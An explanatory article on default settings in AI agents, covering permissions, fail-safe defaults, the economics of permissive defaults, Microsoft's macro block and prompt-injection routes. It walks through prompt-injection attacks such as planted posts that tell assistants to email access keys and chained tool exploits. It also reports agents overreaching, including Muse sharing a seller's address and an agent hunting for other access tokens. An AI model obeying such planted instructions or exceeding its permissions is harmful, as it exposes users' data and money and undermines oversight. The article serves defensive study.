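# Default Settings and Security in AI-Assisted Software

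## What is a default setting, and which ones matter when software can act by itself?

A default setting, or default, is the setting that applies when the user or administrator has not chosen one. Every program has defaults, and most make little difference, but some affect security. For example, whether a phone locks itself after a minute or never locks determines what a stranger can read if the owner leaves it in a taxi.

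AI browsers, personal assistants and coding tools have a further group of defaults because they take actions on the user's behalf. Software that does this is usually called an agent. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation the agent can call, such as reading a file, opening a web page or making a payment. The AI model picks a tool, ordinary software runs it and returns the result, and the model picks again until it has finished or has used up its allowance of steps. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice about a flight, but an agent may already have bought the ticket.

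An agent's permissions determine what it may do. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as one particular form of access, so reading a file and changing it are separate permissions. An agent can get a permission through a permission prompt, a dialog where the user allows or refuses one action before it runs. It can also rely on an allow rule, a stored setting that lets a whole class of actions run without a prompt. A permissive default lets software read, act or connect without any further decision by the user.

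### One request, six defaults

Suppose a colleague named Anna emails an invitation to a two-day meeting in Lisbon, with the dates and the name of a hotel. The recipient asks an AI assistant to book the trip described in the email. Six defaults affect how the assistant carries out this request.

Before the model works on a request, the program around it gathers material. Pirch and colleagues describe how, in open-source agents such as OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own computer, this material can include the chat history, stored preferences and memory, and descriptions of the available tools and add-ons. Which add-ons to load is therefore the first of the six decisions. OpenClaw's add-ons are called skills. A skill describes how to reach a goal, and the model chooses which tools to call at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions in different circumstances. Marketplaces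 offer more than a million skills, and in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones. Other add-ons connect an agent to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The person making the request may not have chosen any of these add-ons. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lets a company's administrator install plugins by default for the whole workspace.

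The model then calls a tool that searches the mailbox for Anna's message, and the next default determines what the assistant can read. A narrow default would let it open only that message, while a permissive one lets it read the whole mailbox, including bank statements and passport scans, and perhaps the calendar and files as well. Reading is risky even though it changes nothing, because whatever the assistant reads joins the text from which the model works out its next step, and current models cannot reliably distinguish data in that text from instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which somebody plants instructions in content that the model reads and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Anyone who can send the traveller an email can try it. The attack surface of a system is the set of all points at which an outsider can influence it or get something out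 of it, and an assistant that can read the whole mailbox has one such point for every possible sender.

To buy anything, the assistant has to reach the airline and the hotel, so it matters which accounts are signed in. An assistant that works in the traveller's everyday browser may start with every login saved there, including the bank's and the employer's, while one that works in a fresh browser starts with none. How much the assistant can help and how much risk it brings both depend on which accounts it can use. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech likens using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, connecting an account in ChatGPT is separate from letting the software use it, and a user can set the default for such use before connecting any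 account.

Another default determines which actions software can take without asking the user. This matters because paying for a flight commits the traveller in a way that comparing flights does not. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes Muse as a personal agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. Connecting a shop, reading the inbox and authorising a purchase are separate permissions in Muse, and Meta says each purchase needs its own approval even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports.

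Other products require approval for different actions, and their behavior doesn't always match their settings page. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT required explicit approval for every action that a permission covered. In agent mode, where it drives a remote browser, the researchers found no way to set permissions for that browser, and it opened Gmail without asking. Anthropic's chatbot Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The researchers attribute this to an automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The draft shows that a setting's label can mislead, although the researchers could observe these closed products only from the outside, and the products change quickly.

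The airline needs the traveller's name and passport number, and a default on where data may be sent decides who else could receive them. Michael and Roesner use nearly the same case to show why one rule doesn't suit all customers. A vendor could block passport details from going to any website except those of recognised airlines, but this would obstruct a traveller who books through a small specialist agency and wouldn't help one who never wants the number shared. ChatGPT may also send a connected app relevant parts of the conversation, and relevant memories if the Memory feature is on, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. A traveller who has mentioned that the Lisbon meeting is really a job interview might not expect a booking app to receive that information. This is an old problem, and Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "confinement" for letting a borrowed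 program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

Once the tickets arrive, the assistant no longer needs access to the mailbox or the card. Whether it keeps that access depends on how long the permission lasts, which users easily misjudge. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed a price with a buyer, sent him Robb's home address and, when the buyer turned up, replied "yep I'm here!" According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which retells the Guardian's report, Robb had seen two options, "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always", and chose the second because he believed Muse would still ask before accepting an offer. His choice covered all his later Marketplace messages and the information he had supplied, including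 his address.

Meta's David Singleton said that in similar reports Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. In the first days after the incident, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used an authorisation it already had. The Guardian's account points mostly to the existing authorisation. Muse did send Robb a message describing the disclosure as its own error, but a model's explanation of its behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Better evidence is that Robb then told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it, and by his account five of them still got the address. An instruction typed into a conversation asks the model to behave differently without withdrawing its permission.

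Revoking an agent's access can be hard even for users who look for the setting. Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, to revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but when they reopened an old session, it still had access. Revoking access also limits only what an agent can see in the future. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data that an agent has already seen.

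### Two principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder list eight design principles for protecting information, and two of them apply to the trip. Under the first, fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, a system denies access by default and specifies the conditions that allow it. They favor this approach because of what happens when designers make mistakes. Suppose the assistant's developers add a payment tool and forget to write a rule for it. If the software blocks everything that hasn't been explicitly allowed, the tool doesn't work and a user complains the same day. If it allows everything that hasn't been explicitly forbidden, payments go through unchecked, and nobody may notice until money is missing.

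Least privilege means that every program runs with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. It governs the size of a grant, where fail-safe defaults govern the situation before any grant. A product can respect one and ignore the other, for instance by starting with no access and then asking for the entire mailbox in one click. For the Lisbon trip the two principles would come out roughly like this:

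| What the default decides | Permissive default | Fail-safe default | Least privilege for this trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which add-ons load | Everything in the catalogue | None | One flight-booking add-on |
| What the assistant can read | Whole mailbox and all files | Nothing | Anna's email and the calendar for those days |
| Which accounts are signed in | Every login in the browser | None | The airline and the hotel |
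| Which actions run without asking | All, payment included | None | Searching and comparing |
| Where data may be sent | Any address | Nowhere | Passport number to the airline, name to the hotel |
| How long a permission lasts | Until someone revokes it | No standing permission | Until the booking is complete |

The right-hand column is harder to achieve for an agent than for the programs of 1975. The author of a payroll program knows in advance which files it needs. A model picks its steps as it goes, so the traveller cannot list them beforehand. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of the principles as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to review the design, rather than as a breach of an absolute rule.

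Fail-safe defaults require less foresight, since a vendor can set them before it knows what tasks the software will do. Pirch and colleagues' attacks on four open-source agents show some of what can happen without them. The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever possible, because a typical user would run those, and counted an attack as successful if it worked within three tries. All sixteen attacks succeeded against OpenClaw, which by default has no sandbox (limits that the operating system places on the files and network addresses a program can reach). The researchers also blame immature code. Only seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw, a rewrite with security as its main aim, partly because it lacks features that some of the other attacks need. Stricter settings were available, but choosing them takes expert knowledge, and the researchers argue that security should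 not depend on the user having it.

### Four ways an agent does harm

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic engineering post about the company's coding agent, draws on an internal log of incidents and gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first problem is overeager behaviour, in which the agent works towards the user's goal but takes a step the user would not have approved. In one case, an agent met a login error during a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which might have belonged to a different job. An overeager travel assistant might find that the airline declines the traveller's card and pay with a company card whose details it found in an old email. Any action beyond what the user asked for or authorised is called overreach. The default that controls what the assistant can read matters most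 here, because an assistant that can open only Anna's message never finds the company card.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as one that exists only for testing. In one case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have been somebody else's. Similarly, if Anna's email also mentions the dates of last year's meeting, the assistant may pick the wrong month for a non-refundable ticket. A prompt before payment gives the traveller a chance to catch the mistake if they read the dates.

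In prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from outside. Anthropic gives the example of a file that tells the assistant to post the user's stored secrets to a web address "for validation". On the trip, a hotel's page could include an instruction for assistants to send a passport scan to some address for the same false reason. Two defaults can prevent this if the vendor has set them narrowly. The assistant may be unable to open the scan, and it may be unable to send anything to that address.

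The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Such an assistant might book Lisbon correctly and then store the traveller's login details for later use that does not serve the traveller. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see misalignment in practice, but that statement dates from the time of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and is now dated. Bot Mutiny keeps a running list of OpenAI agents that acted without authorisation, including breaches of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Australian Medicare portal. Unauthorised access does not by itself show whether an agent had a separate aim or overshot a task it was given. The distinction matters less when choosing a default, because a permission that ended with the booking is of no use to the assistant afterwards, whatever its reason for wanting to use it. Anthropic similarly says of its own safeguard that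 the defence in all four cases is to block the action.

The strictest setting is not necessarily the right one. With every fail-safe default in the table still in force, the assistant cannot open Anna's email. She has to approve each permission that would make it useful, and people tire of making decisions. When Anthropic wrote its post, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file, and users approved 93% of the prompts. Access also improves the product, since agents perform better the more they know about a user, as Sataua notes. The vendor still has to decide what an agent may do before the user has chosen anything, because a product that ships without such a decision still has a default.

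## Why do companies ship permissive defaults, and why do users keep them?

Experiments suggest that many people keep the default they are given, so a vendor's choice of default matters. These experiments usually offer two groups the same choice and vary only what happens if people do nothing. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ-donation experiment in which 82% of participants chose to donate when donation was the default, and 42% when it was not. When participants had to choose with neither option preselected, 79% donated. So the non-donation default kept many people at a setting they would probably not have picked if asked.

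### Why users stay with the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 datasets from 55 studies, with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default raised its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or 0.63 after adjusting for multiple results from the same article. For yes-or-no choices, the increase was about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely. Of the 58 datasets, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default reduced uptake. Effects were larger when people were buying a product or service, which is probably the category closest to software.

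Researchers have considered three explanations for why users keep defaults. Changing a setting takes effort, because the user has to find it and work out what it does. People may also read the preselected option as the maker's advice. Finally, the default may become the reference point for judging the alternatives. A traveller whose assistant already reads the whole mailbox may feel that a narrower setting is a loss, even though they might never have asked for the wider one.

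To compare the explanations, two trained raters scored each study on how strongly its design involved each one. Studies that scored higher on endorsement or reference point tended to find larger effects, while effort made no measurable difference. Jachimowicz and colleagues advise caution about the effort result, because the scores were rough and the experiments rarely varied how hard it was to switch. Governments and companies do vary this. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. The desktop agent in which Michael and Roesner could find no way to revoke access to a folder also makes switching hard.

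Averages like these may be too high, because journals tend to publish studies that find an effect. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) re-analysed a large collection of experiments on nudges, which are techniques, such as defaults, that steer people's choices without removing any option. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04 after they corrected for missing studies. For the group of techniques that includes defaults, the corrected average was 0.12, or 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study, and the evidence did not settle whether the true average was above zero.

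Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. About 91% of the published estimates are positive, so a curve centred near zero fits them only if a great many negative results went unpublished. A lopsided spread, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, would fit the same data without so many missing results. Even under the model Maier's team used, the effects in the expected direction average 0.26. Maier and colleagues also accept that some nudges may work.

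Neither of these analyses looks at defaults alone. Jachimowicz and colleagues ran their own test for missing studies, which suggested that, if anything, studies with large effects had gone unpublished, but they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. The 27-point figure is therefore uncertain and may well be too high. The claim that a default can shift choices a lot in some settings is safer, because it doesn't depend on the average. *The Limits of Defaults* cites a study of new employees in which 86% joined a retirement plan when it was the default and 50% when it was not.

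The literature search ended in May 2017, so none of these experiments involved today's AI agents. Participants in an experiment normally see the options, but someone using an agent may not know that a setting exists. One developer interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) realised only in the middle of a coding session that his assistant could run scripts on his computer, and was alarmed that "it can do anything it wants". Other developers in the same study had already restricted their agents.

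Users are more likely to notice a strict default than a permissive one. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed software practitioners about the permission prompts of coding agents. One complained that the prompts defeated the point of being faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something", and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions. Prompts give users a reason to reconsider a strict default many times a day, but users may not notice a permissive one until something goes wrong. If so, permissive defaults should last longer than strict ones, whichever the user would have preferred.

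### What a strict default costs the company

New users often judge a product in the first few minutes. Suppose someone tries two assistants on the Lisbon trip. One reads Anna's email and comes back with flights. The other asks for access to the mail, then the calendar, then the airline account, and gets stuck if the user refuses any of these. The user will probably conclude that the second assistant doesn't work very well. In a ten-minute trial, the user can easily see which assistant is faster, but not what an attacker could reach through each one. Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, argues in Computer Weekly's *Why organisations must block AI browsers* that AI browsers typically come with settings that favour user experience over security. Many retain usage data by default.

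The pattern is older than AI. In a paper excerpted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), Anderson and Moore call "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets. A software company that wins early can keep its lead, because customers find it hard to leave and each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. To win, it needs outside developers to build on its platform, and security makes their work harder. Buyers also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones, so they won't pay more for security. A company that wants other firms to write add-ons for its AI agent is in much the same position.

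The losses from an attack fall largely on other people. Moore and Anderson (2011) observe that systems are prone to fail when the person responsible for protecting them doesn't suffer from the failure. Banks encourage customers to bank online because it saves on branches, even though customers bear some of the losses from the resulting fraud. Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker an externality.

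An example with invented numbers shows why a vendor might keep a permissive default. Suppose an assistant has a million users and can read each user's whole mailbox by default. Each year attackers exploit that access against 1,000 users, who lose $1,500 each on average. A narrower default, which lets the assistant open one message at a time, would prevent 800 of these attacks and save $1.2 million. But 30,000 users would find the assistant tiresome and leave, and the vendor earns $20 a year from each of them. The vendor bears a tenth of any attack losses, through refunds, support and damage to its reputation, while the victims, their banks and their employers bear the rest. The narrower default would therefore save the vendor $120,000 a year but lose it $600,000 in earnings.

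| Yearly effect of the narrower default (illustrative) | Vendor | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 users leave | −$600,000 | −$100,000 | −$700,000 |
| Remaining users spend time on extra clicks | $0 | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| 800 attacks do not happen | +$120,000 | +$1,080,000 | +$1,200,000 |
| Net | −$480,000 | +$780,000 | +$300,000 |

The narrower default is better overall by $300,000, but a vendor that counts only its own costs and savings will reject it. The vendor would choose it if it had to bear more than half of the attack losses. The permissive default would be better if the narrower one prevented only 500 attacks, because the narrower one would then save $750,000 and cost $900,000. Because of the externality, the vendor's choice is a poor guide to the best setting, but the strictest setting is not necessarily the best.

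*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that individuals as well as companies capture the immediate gains from unverified AI work, while the costs fall on others or come later. An employee who gives an agent unrestricted access to the company's files finishes early, but the employer bears most of the risk.

Competition doesn't always weaken safety, though. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. The agencies pay for their chatbots' mistakes, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't cover the full benefit of its safety spending. These results depend on who pays for accidents. Tsoy's agencies pay for their own, whereas the vendor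 in the example above passes on nine tenths of the cost. Tsoy also assumes that spending on safety never makes the product less useful, but companies deciding whether to narrow a default worry about exactly that.

### How Microsoft changed the default for Office macros

In 2022 Microsoft tightened a default that some customers' businesses relied on. The default governed macros, which are small programs inside Office documents that people use to automate repetitive work. Attackers email documents whose macros install malware. According to Trend Micro's *Microsoft Rolls Out Office 2016 With Anti-macro Malware Feature* (2016), Office had disabled macros by default since the 2003 version. But anyone who opened such a file saw a warning with an "Enable content" button, and one click ran the macro, so attackers wrote documents that persuaded people to click it.

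By 2016, macros featured in 98% of the Office-targeted threats detected by one of Microsoft's business services, according to the company's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*. That figure includes attacks that failed. The new feature blocked macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to run them, but an administrator had to turn it on. Six years later it was still off by default, as Sophos' *At last Office macros from the internet to be blocked by default* noted. In early 2022, the security firm Expel found that macro-enabled Word documents and zipped JavaScript files had started 82% of the incidents it classed as leading up to ransomware, according to IT Brew's *After some block and forth Microsoft stops Office macros by default* (2022).

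Microsoft announced in February 2022 that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* explains that Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to such files. When Office finds the label on a document with macros, it blocks them and shows a banner without the "Enable content" button. The user can still tick "Unblock" in the file's properties in Windows, unless a policy forbids it, and an administrator can exempt particular folders or publishers. In TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative welcomed the change because "a user will click on any warning".

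Preview versions of Office began blocking internet macros in April, and complaints followed. On 30 June a software business owner, akountourides (2022), posted *The issue with blocking internet macros by default in Office!* on Microsoft's forum, saying they were "hugely concerned" about the effect on clients. A week later a Microsoft employee said the company had begun to reverse the change because of feedback (The Hacker News, 2022). Microsoft did not publish that feedback, but Krebs on Security quotes a report that users couldn't find the "Unblock" button. The company called the reversal temporary and resumed the rollout on 20 July with revised instructions for users and administrators, according to ThreatDown's *Microsoft appears to be rolling back Office Macro blocking* (2022). The block reached the main release of Office for Windows from 27 July and the slowest business release in January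 2023. During the reversal Microsoft was hearing from customers whose macros had stopped working, while those whom the block had saved from an infection would mostly not have known it.

Attackers gave up macros quickly. Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that macro use in the email campaigns it analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using the main type of macro in October and just over 21 in June. Most users did not yet have the block in June, so the block cannot have directly caused the whole fall. Proofpoint thinks attackers were responding to Microsoft's announcements, which began in October 2021 with an older type of Excel macro. The decline continued once the block was in place. IBM (2024) recorded 93% less spam carrying documents with the main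 type of macro in 2023 than in 2022.

The attackers moved to other kinds of file. Over the same nine months, Proofpoint saw campaigns using container files (archives and disk images) and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175%. A container could get around the new default because Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet but not the document inside. Microsoft fixed part of this in November 2022, and prominent criminal groups then used disk images much less, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft's decision to block macros* (2023). Early in 2023 several groups switched to attachments for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, but they had largely stopped by the time Microsoft blocked dangerous files inside those too. Attackers then turned to PDFs and web links. Links are harder to stop because no company can block every email that contains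 one.

These figures don't show that fewer people fell victim overall, because they count campaigns and messages, and the newer methods also led to ransomware. The change did make attackers' work harder. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* found that no single reliable technique had replaced macros and that criminals had to keep experimenting. The case also suggests that it matters a great deal who has to act. Administrators had been able to block macros this way since 2016, but attackers went on using them until Microsoft made the block the default. Macros had been nominally off for nearly twenty years, so the decisive step may have been removing the easy click that enabled them.

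An AI assistant would be harder than Office to protect by blocking outside content. Most people never need to run a macro from a stranger, so Office could block nearly all such macros with modest disruption. An assistant that could not read anything from outside could not book a trip from an email.

### The case for permissive defaults

Defenders of permissive defaults argue that security settings protect only people who keep using the product and leave them on. If a company locks its assistant down until it is useless, some users will turn it off. Others will bypass the controls or move to a rival with fewer safeguards, and end up less safe than they would have been with a moderately permissive default. The practitioner who tired of clicking every ten seconds bypassed permissions without first looking for a slightly looser setting.

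The Office case partly supports this. An administrator who needs macros from a particular website can mark the site as trusted, but Microsoft warns that this gives the entire site elevated permissions for purposes unrelated to Office, so the workaround can allow more than the block prevented. Still, Microsoft kept the strict default after pausing it for two weeks and explaining the exceptions better. It could probably risk annoying people because a business that depends on Office can't easily leave, whereas someone trying out an AI browser can quickly go back to their old one.

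The argument is weaker where a limit would rarely get in the way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions ruled out ever letting an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information. People may be stricter in a survey than at work, and the results may not apply to travellers, few of whom are software practitioners. Still, a coding tool that blocked access to such data by default would match what most of these respondents say they want, and they would have little reason to bypass the block.

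## How does acting automatically give an attacker more to work with?

An attack through an agent usually needs three things: content that an outsider can write and the agent will read, access to something worth stealing or changing, and a way to get the data out or make the agent act. A block on sensitive data takes away the second. An assistant that stops for its user at every step may still offer all three, but the user has a chance to notice something odd after the agent reads the content and before it sends anything. If the assistant acts automatically, nobody is checking at that point.

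*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes such an attack. A user asks an assistant for recent social-media posts about a security conference. The search finds an attacker's post because it mentions the conference. The post also asks any AI assistant to run a "routine diagnostic", which means opening a settings file that holds the user's access keys and emailing the contents to the attacker. The assistant has separate tools for searching posts, reading files and sending mail, and all of them work as intended. If the assistant runs tools without asking, the user sees only the list of posts. The attacker didn't have to break into anything or know what was on the user's computer.

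Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. They found that 1,062 of the tools, or 8.7%, could be used in this kind of attack, and that 27% of the servers had at least one. That is a small share of the tools, but an attacker needs only one for each step.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is the best-known warning about this combination. It describes the danger of combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal that data. A single email tool can supply all three, because it can read private messages, receive messages from strangers, and send messages. Ways for data to leave are also easy to overlook. For example, a tool that loads images from the web can leak a password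 by including it in the address of the image it requests.

When researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually responded by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. Willison points out that no vendor can do this for users who mix tools from different makers, and advises them to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it can [A] process untrustworthy inputs, [B] access sensitive systems or private data, and [C] change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. The two rules agree about the way in and differ on the rest:

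| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What is at risk | Private data | Private data and sensitive systems |
| How the attack ends | Data reach the attacker | Data reach the attacker, or the agent changes something |
| What the rule applies to | The agent's combined tools | What the agent can do in one session |
| If a task needs all three | Avoid the combination | Require human approval or another reliable check |

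A hidden instruction on a hotel's page could make the assistant cancel the traveller's flight home. The trifecta doesn't cover this attack because no data leaves the system, but the Rule of Two does, because the assistant reads outside content, has access to the airline account and changes a booking. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule's addition of state changes for this reason.

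On reflection he also objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including the pair of untrustworthy inputs and changing state, which can do harm even when the agent has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. The airline account is both a sensitive system and something the agent can change, so access to it gives the agent two properties. A developer who wrongly decides that a system doesn't matter will count two properties in an agent that has three.

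The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and holds private information, so Meta restricts what it can do. The user must confirm each booking or payment. The assistant also may not open web addresses it has composed itself, a restriction that would stop the image trick. Meta acknowledges that the design can still fail if the user confirms actions without checking them.

### Counting the routes

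The number of possible attacks grows quickly with what an assistant can reach. Suppose the Lisbon assistant reads four kinds of outside content: emails, web pages, calendar invitations and shared documents. It can open five private stores: the mailbox, the files, the calendar, the contacts and its own memory of past conversations. It can send data out in three ways: email, web requests and chat messages. Each kind of attack route combines one kind of content, one store and one way out, so there are 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 kinds. For example, an instruction in a calendar invitation might lead the assistant to copy a passport scan from the files into a web request.

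If the assistant has only one source, one store and one outgoing channel for the task, there is only one kind of route (1 × 1 × 1) for data to leave. If its outgoing channels are off, there are none. An attacker might still get it to delete a file or cancel a flight, since these attacks don't require sending data out.

Multiplying is reasonable only if any source can influence what the assistant does with any store or channel, as is the case in many current designs. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of the agents they tested put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context. A new add-on can therefore create more routes than it seems to. A fourth outgoing channel would add 20 kinds of route. An add-on that is a source, a store and a channel, such as a second email account, would raise the total to 5 × 6 × 4 = 120.

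The number of routes doesn't measure how likely an attack is, because an attacker needs only one and some are much easier to use than others. Anyone can send the traveller an email, but few people can edit a company's shared documents, so closing the other 59 routes achieves little if email stays open.

An attack also fails if the model ignores the planted instruction, and models have become better at this. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned, in which none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its newer models running with an automated reviewer. But the attempts came from 72 prepared scenarios, and a real attacker can keep adjusting the wording. Willison also describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers kept adjusting their attacks against 12 published defences. They got past most of them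 more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks. This shows that withstanding a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that the models in Anthropic's test would fail too, because the defences are older than those models.

Limiting the functions an agent can call helps even when the model is easy to fool. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran an agent based on gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on banking and office-chat tasks with planted instructions. The attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 7% of the time when the core of the operating system let it call only the functions its task needed. Without an attack, the restricted agent completed 58% of its tasks and the unrestricted one 68%, a difference that could be due to chance.

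All the attacks that still worked used functions the task needed. About half sent the attacker money through the function the agent had for paying a bill. Alhindi took the list of functions for each task from the benchmark's own solution, and calls this a best case. A vendor has to choose its defaults before it knows the task, so it would probably allow more functions.

### What a default does to the expected loss

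A simple expression separates the ways in which a default can matter:

Expected loss = Σᵢ (nᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ × Lᵢ)

Here *i* is a type of action, such as sending an email or making a payment, and the sum runs over all types. For each type, *n* is the number of times the agent attempts the action in a year, *h* is the chance that an attempt is harmful, *u* is the chance that nothing blocks a harmful attempt, and *L* is the average loss when one goes through.

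Defaults about tools and accounts change *n*, while defaults about permission prompts and automated reviewers change *u*. If the assistant has no payment tool, *n* is zero for payments, and nobody has to recognise a harmful payment. Prompts and reviewers work only as well as the person or model can tell a harmful action from a harmless one.

Anthropic measured *u* for coding agents by recruiting 1,053 paid testers and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, 13.6% of the testers refused the command, and Anthropic's automated reviewer would have blocked 89% of these commands. That makes *u* about 0.864 for people and 0.11 for the reviewer. The example below applies these values to an assistant that sends email. The other numbers are invented: one email in 1,000 is harmful, and a harmful email costs $2,000.

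| Default (illustrative) | Emails a year | Chance of no block | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends without any check | 1,000 | 1 | $2,000 |
| User approves each email | 1,000 | 0.864 | $1,728 |
| Automated reviewer checks each email | 1,000 | 0.11 | $220 |
| Sends without any check, but only about bookings | 50 | 1 | $100 |
| Automated reviewer, and the user delegates ten times as much | 10,000 | 0.11 | $2,200 |

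The narrow default does best here even though it detects nothing, but the user has to write the other 950 emails. The last row shows that a better check can come with a larger loss. Without prompts to click through, people may hand over more work, and once attempts rise nearly eightfold, the reviewer no longer has an advantage over the user. The user may still find this worthwhile, since the assistant also does ten times as much work.

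In practice the factors affect one another. An assistant that reads mail from strangers has a higher *h* than one that reads only Anna's. An attacker who can try repeatedly raises *n* and also learns what gets past the check, so a value of *u* measured with one planted command may be too optimistic.

### How harmless defaults combine

Four common defaults that look reasonable separately can together let an attacker obtain private data. The assistant reads new mail automatically, stays signed in to the user's accounts, remembers earlier approvals, and loads add-ons that someone else chose. Suppose the traveller once clicked "always allow" for replies to hotels. Weeks later, an email arrives overnight that appears to come from the hotel in Lisbon and requests a bank statement to guarantee the room. The assistant reads the email and, because it is still signed in to the bank, downloads the statement.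 An add-on that the employer installed for everyone converts the file, and the stored approval lets the assistant send the reply.

Automatic reading gave the attacker a way in, the bank login gave access to something worth stealing, and the stored approval removed the traveller's last chance to check. OpenAI describes a similar case in which a user asks an agent to respond to overnight emails, and a planted email leads the agent to find and share bank statements.

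Checking each part of a system separately can miss attacks that combine several parts. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones such as deletion. An attacker can use the first tool to write a deletion command into a script, then use the second to run the script. This works because the second tool checks only the command it receives, not the contents of the script.

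Their scanner examined 10,121 MCP servers and produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 31% involved a chain of tools. Most of these reports remain unconfirmed, so they don't show how common such flaws are. But the researchers tested 20 of the chains by hand and reproduced 19. Running only the last tool in each of those 19 never produced the harmful effect. Checking every combination is also a lot of work, since 10 tools make 45 pairs and 100 tools make 4,950.

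Agents, like tools, can be unsafe in combination. Alhindi built an accounts office with five agents, each of which satisfied the Rule of Two by itself. Only one read email from outside, and it could not open the firm's records or make payments, but it did pass text to the other agents. Alhindi sent the office an email with a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank details. The instruction reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and in seven of those the agent changed the details. No money was lost, because the office had approved the invoices with the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

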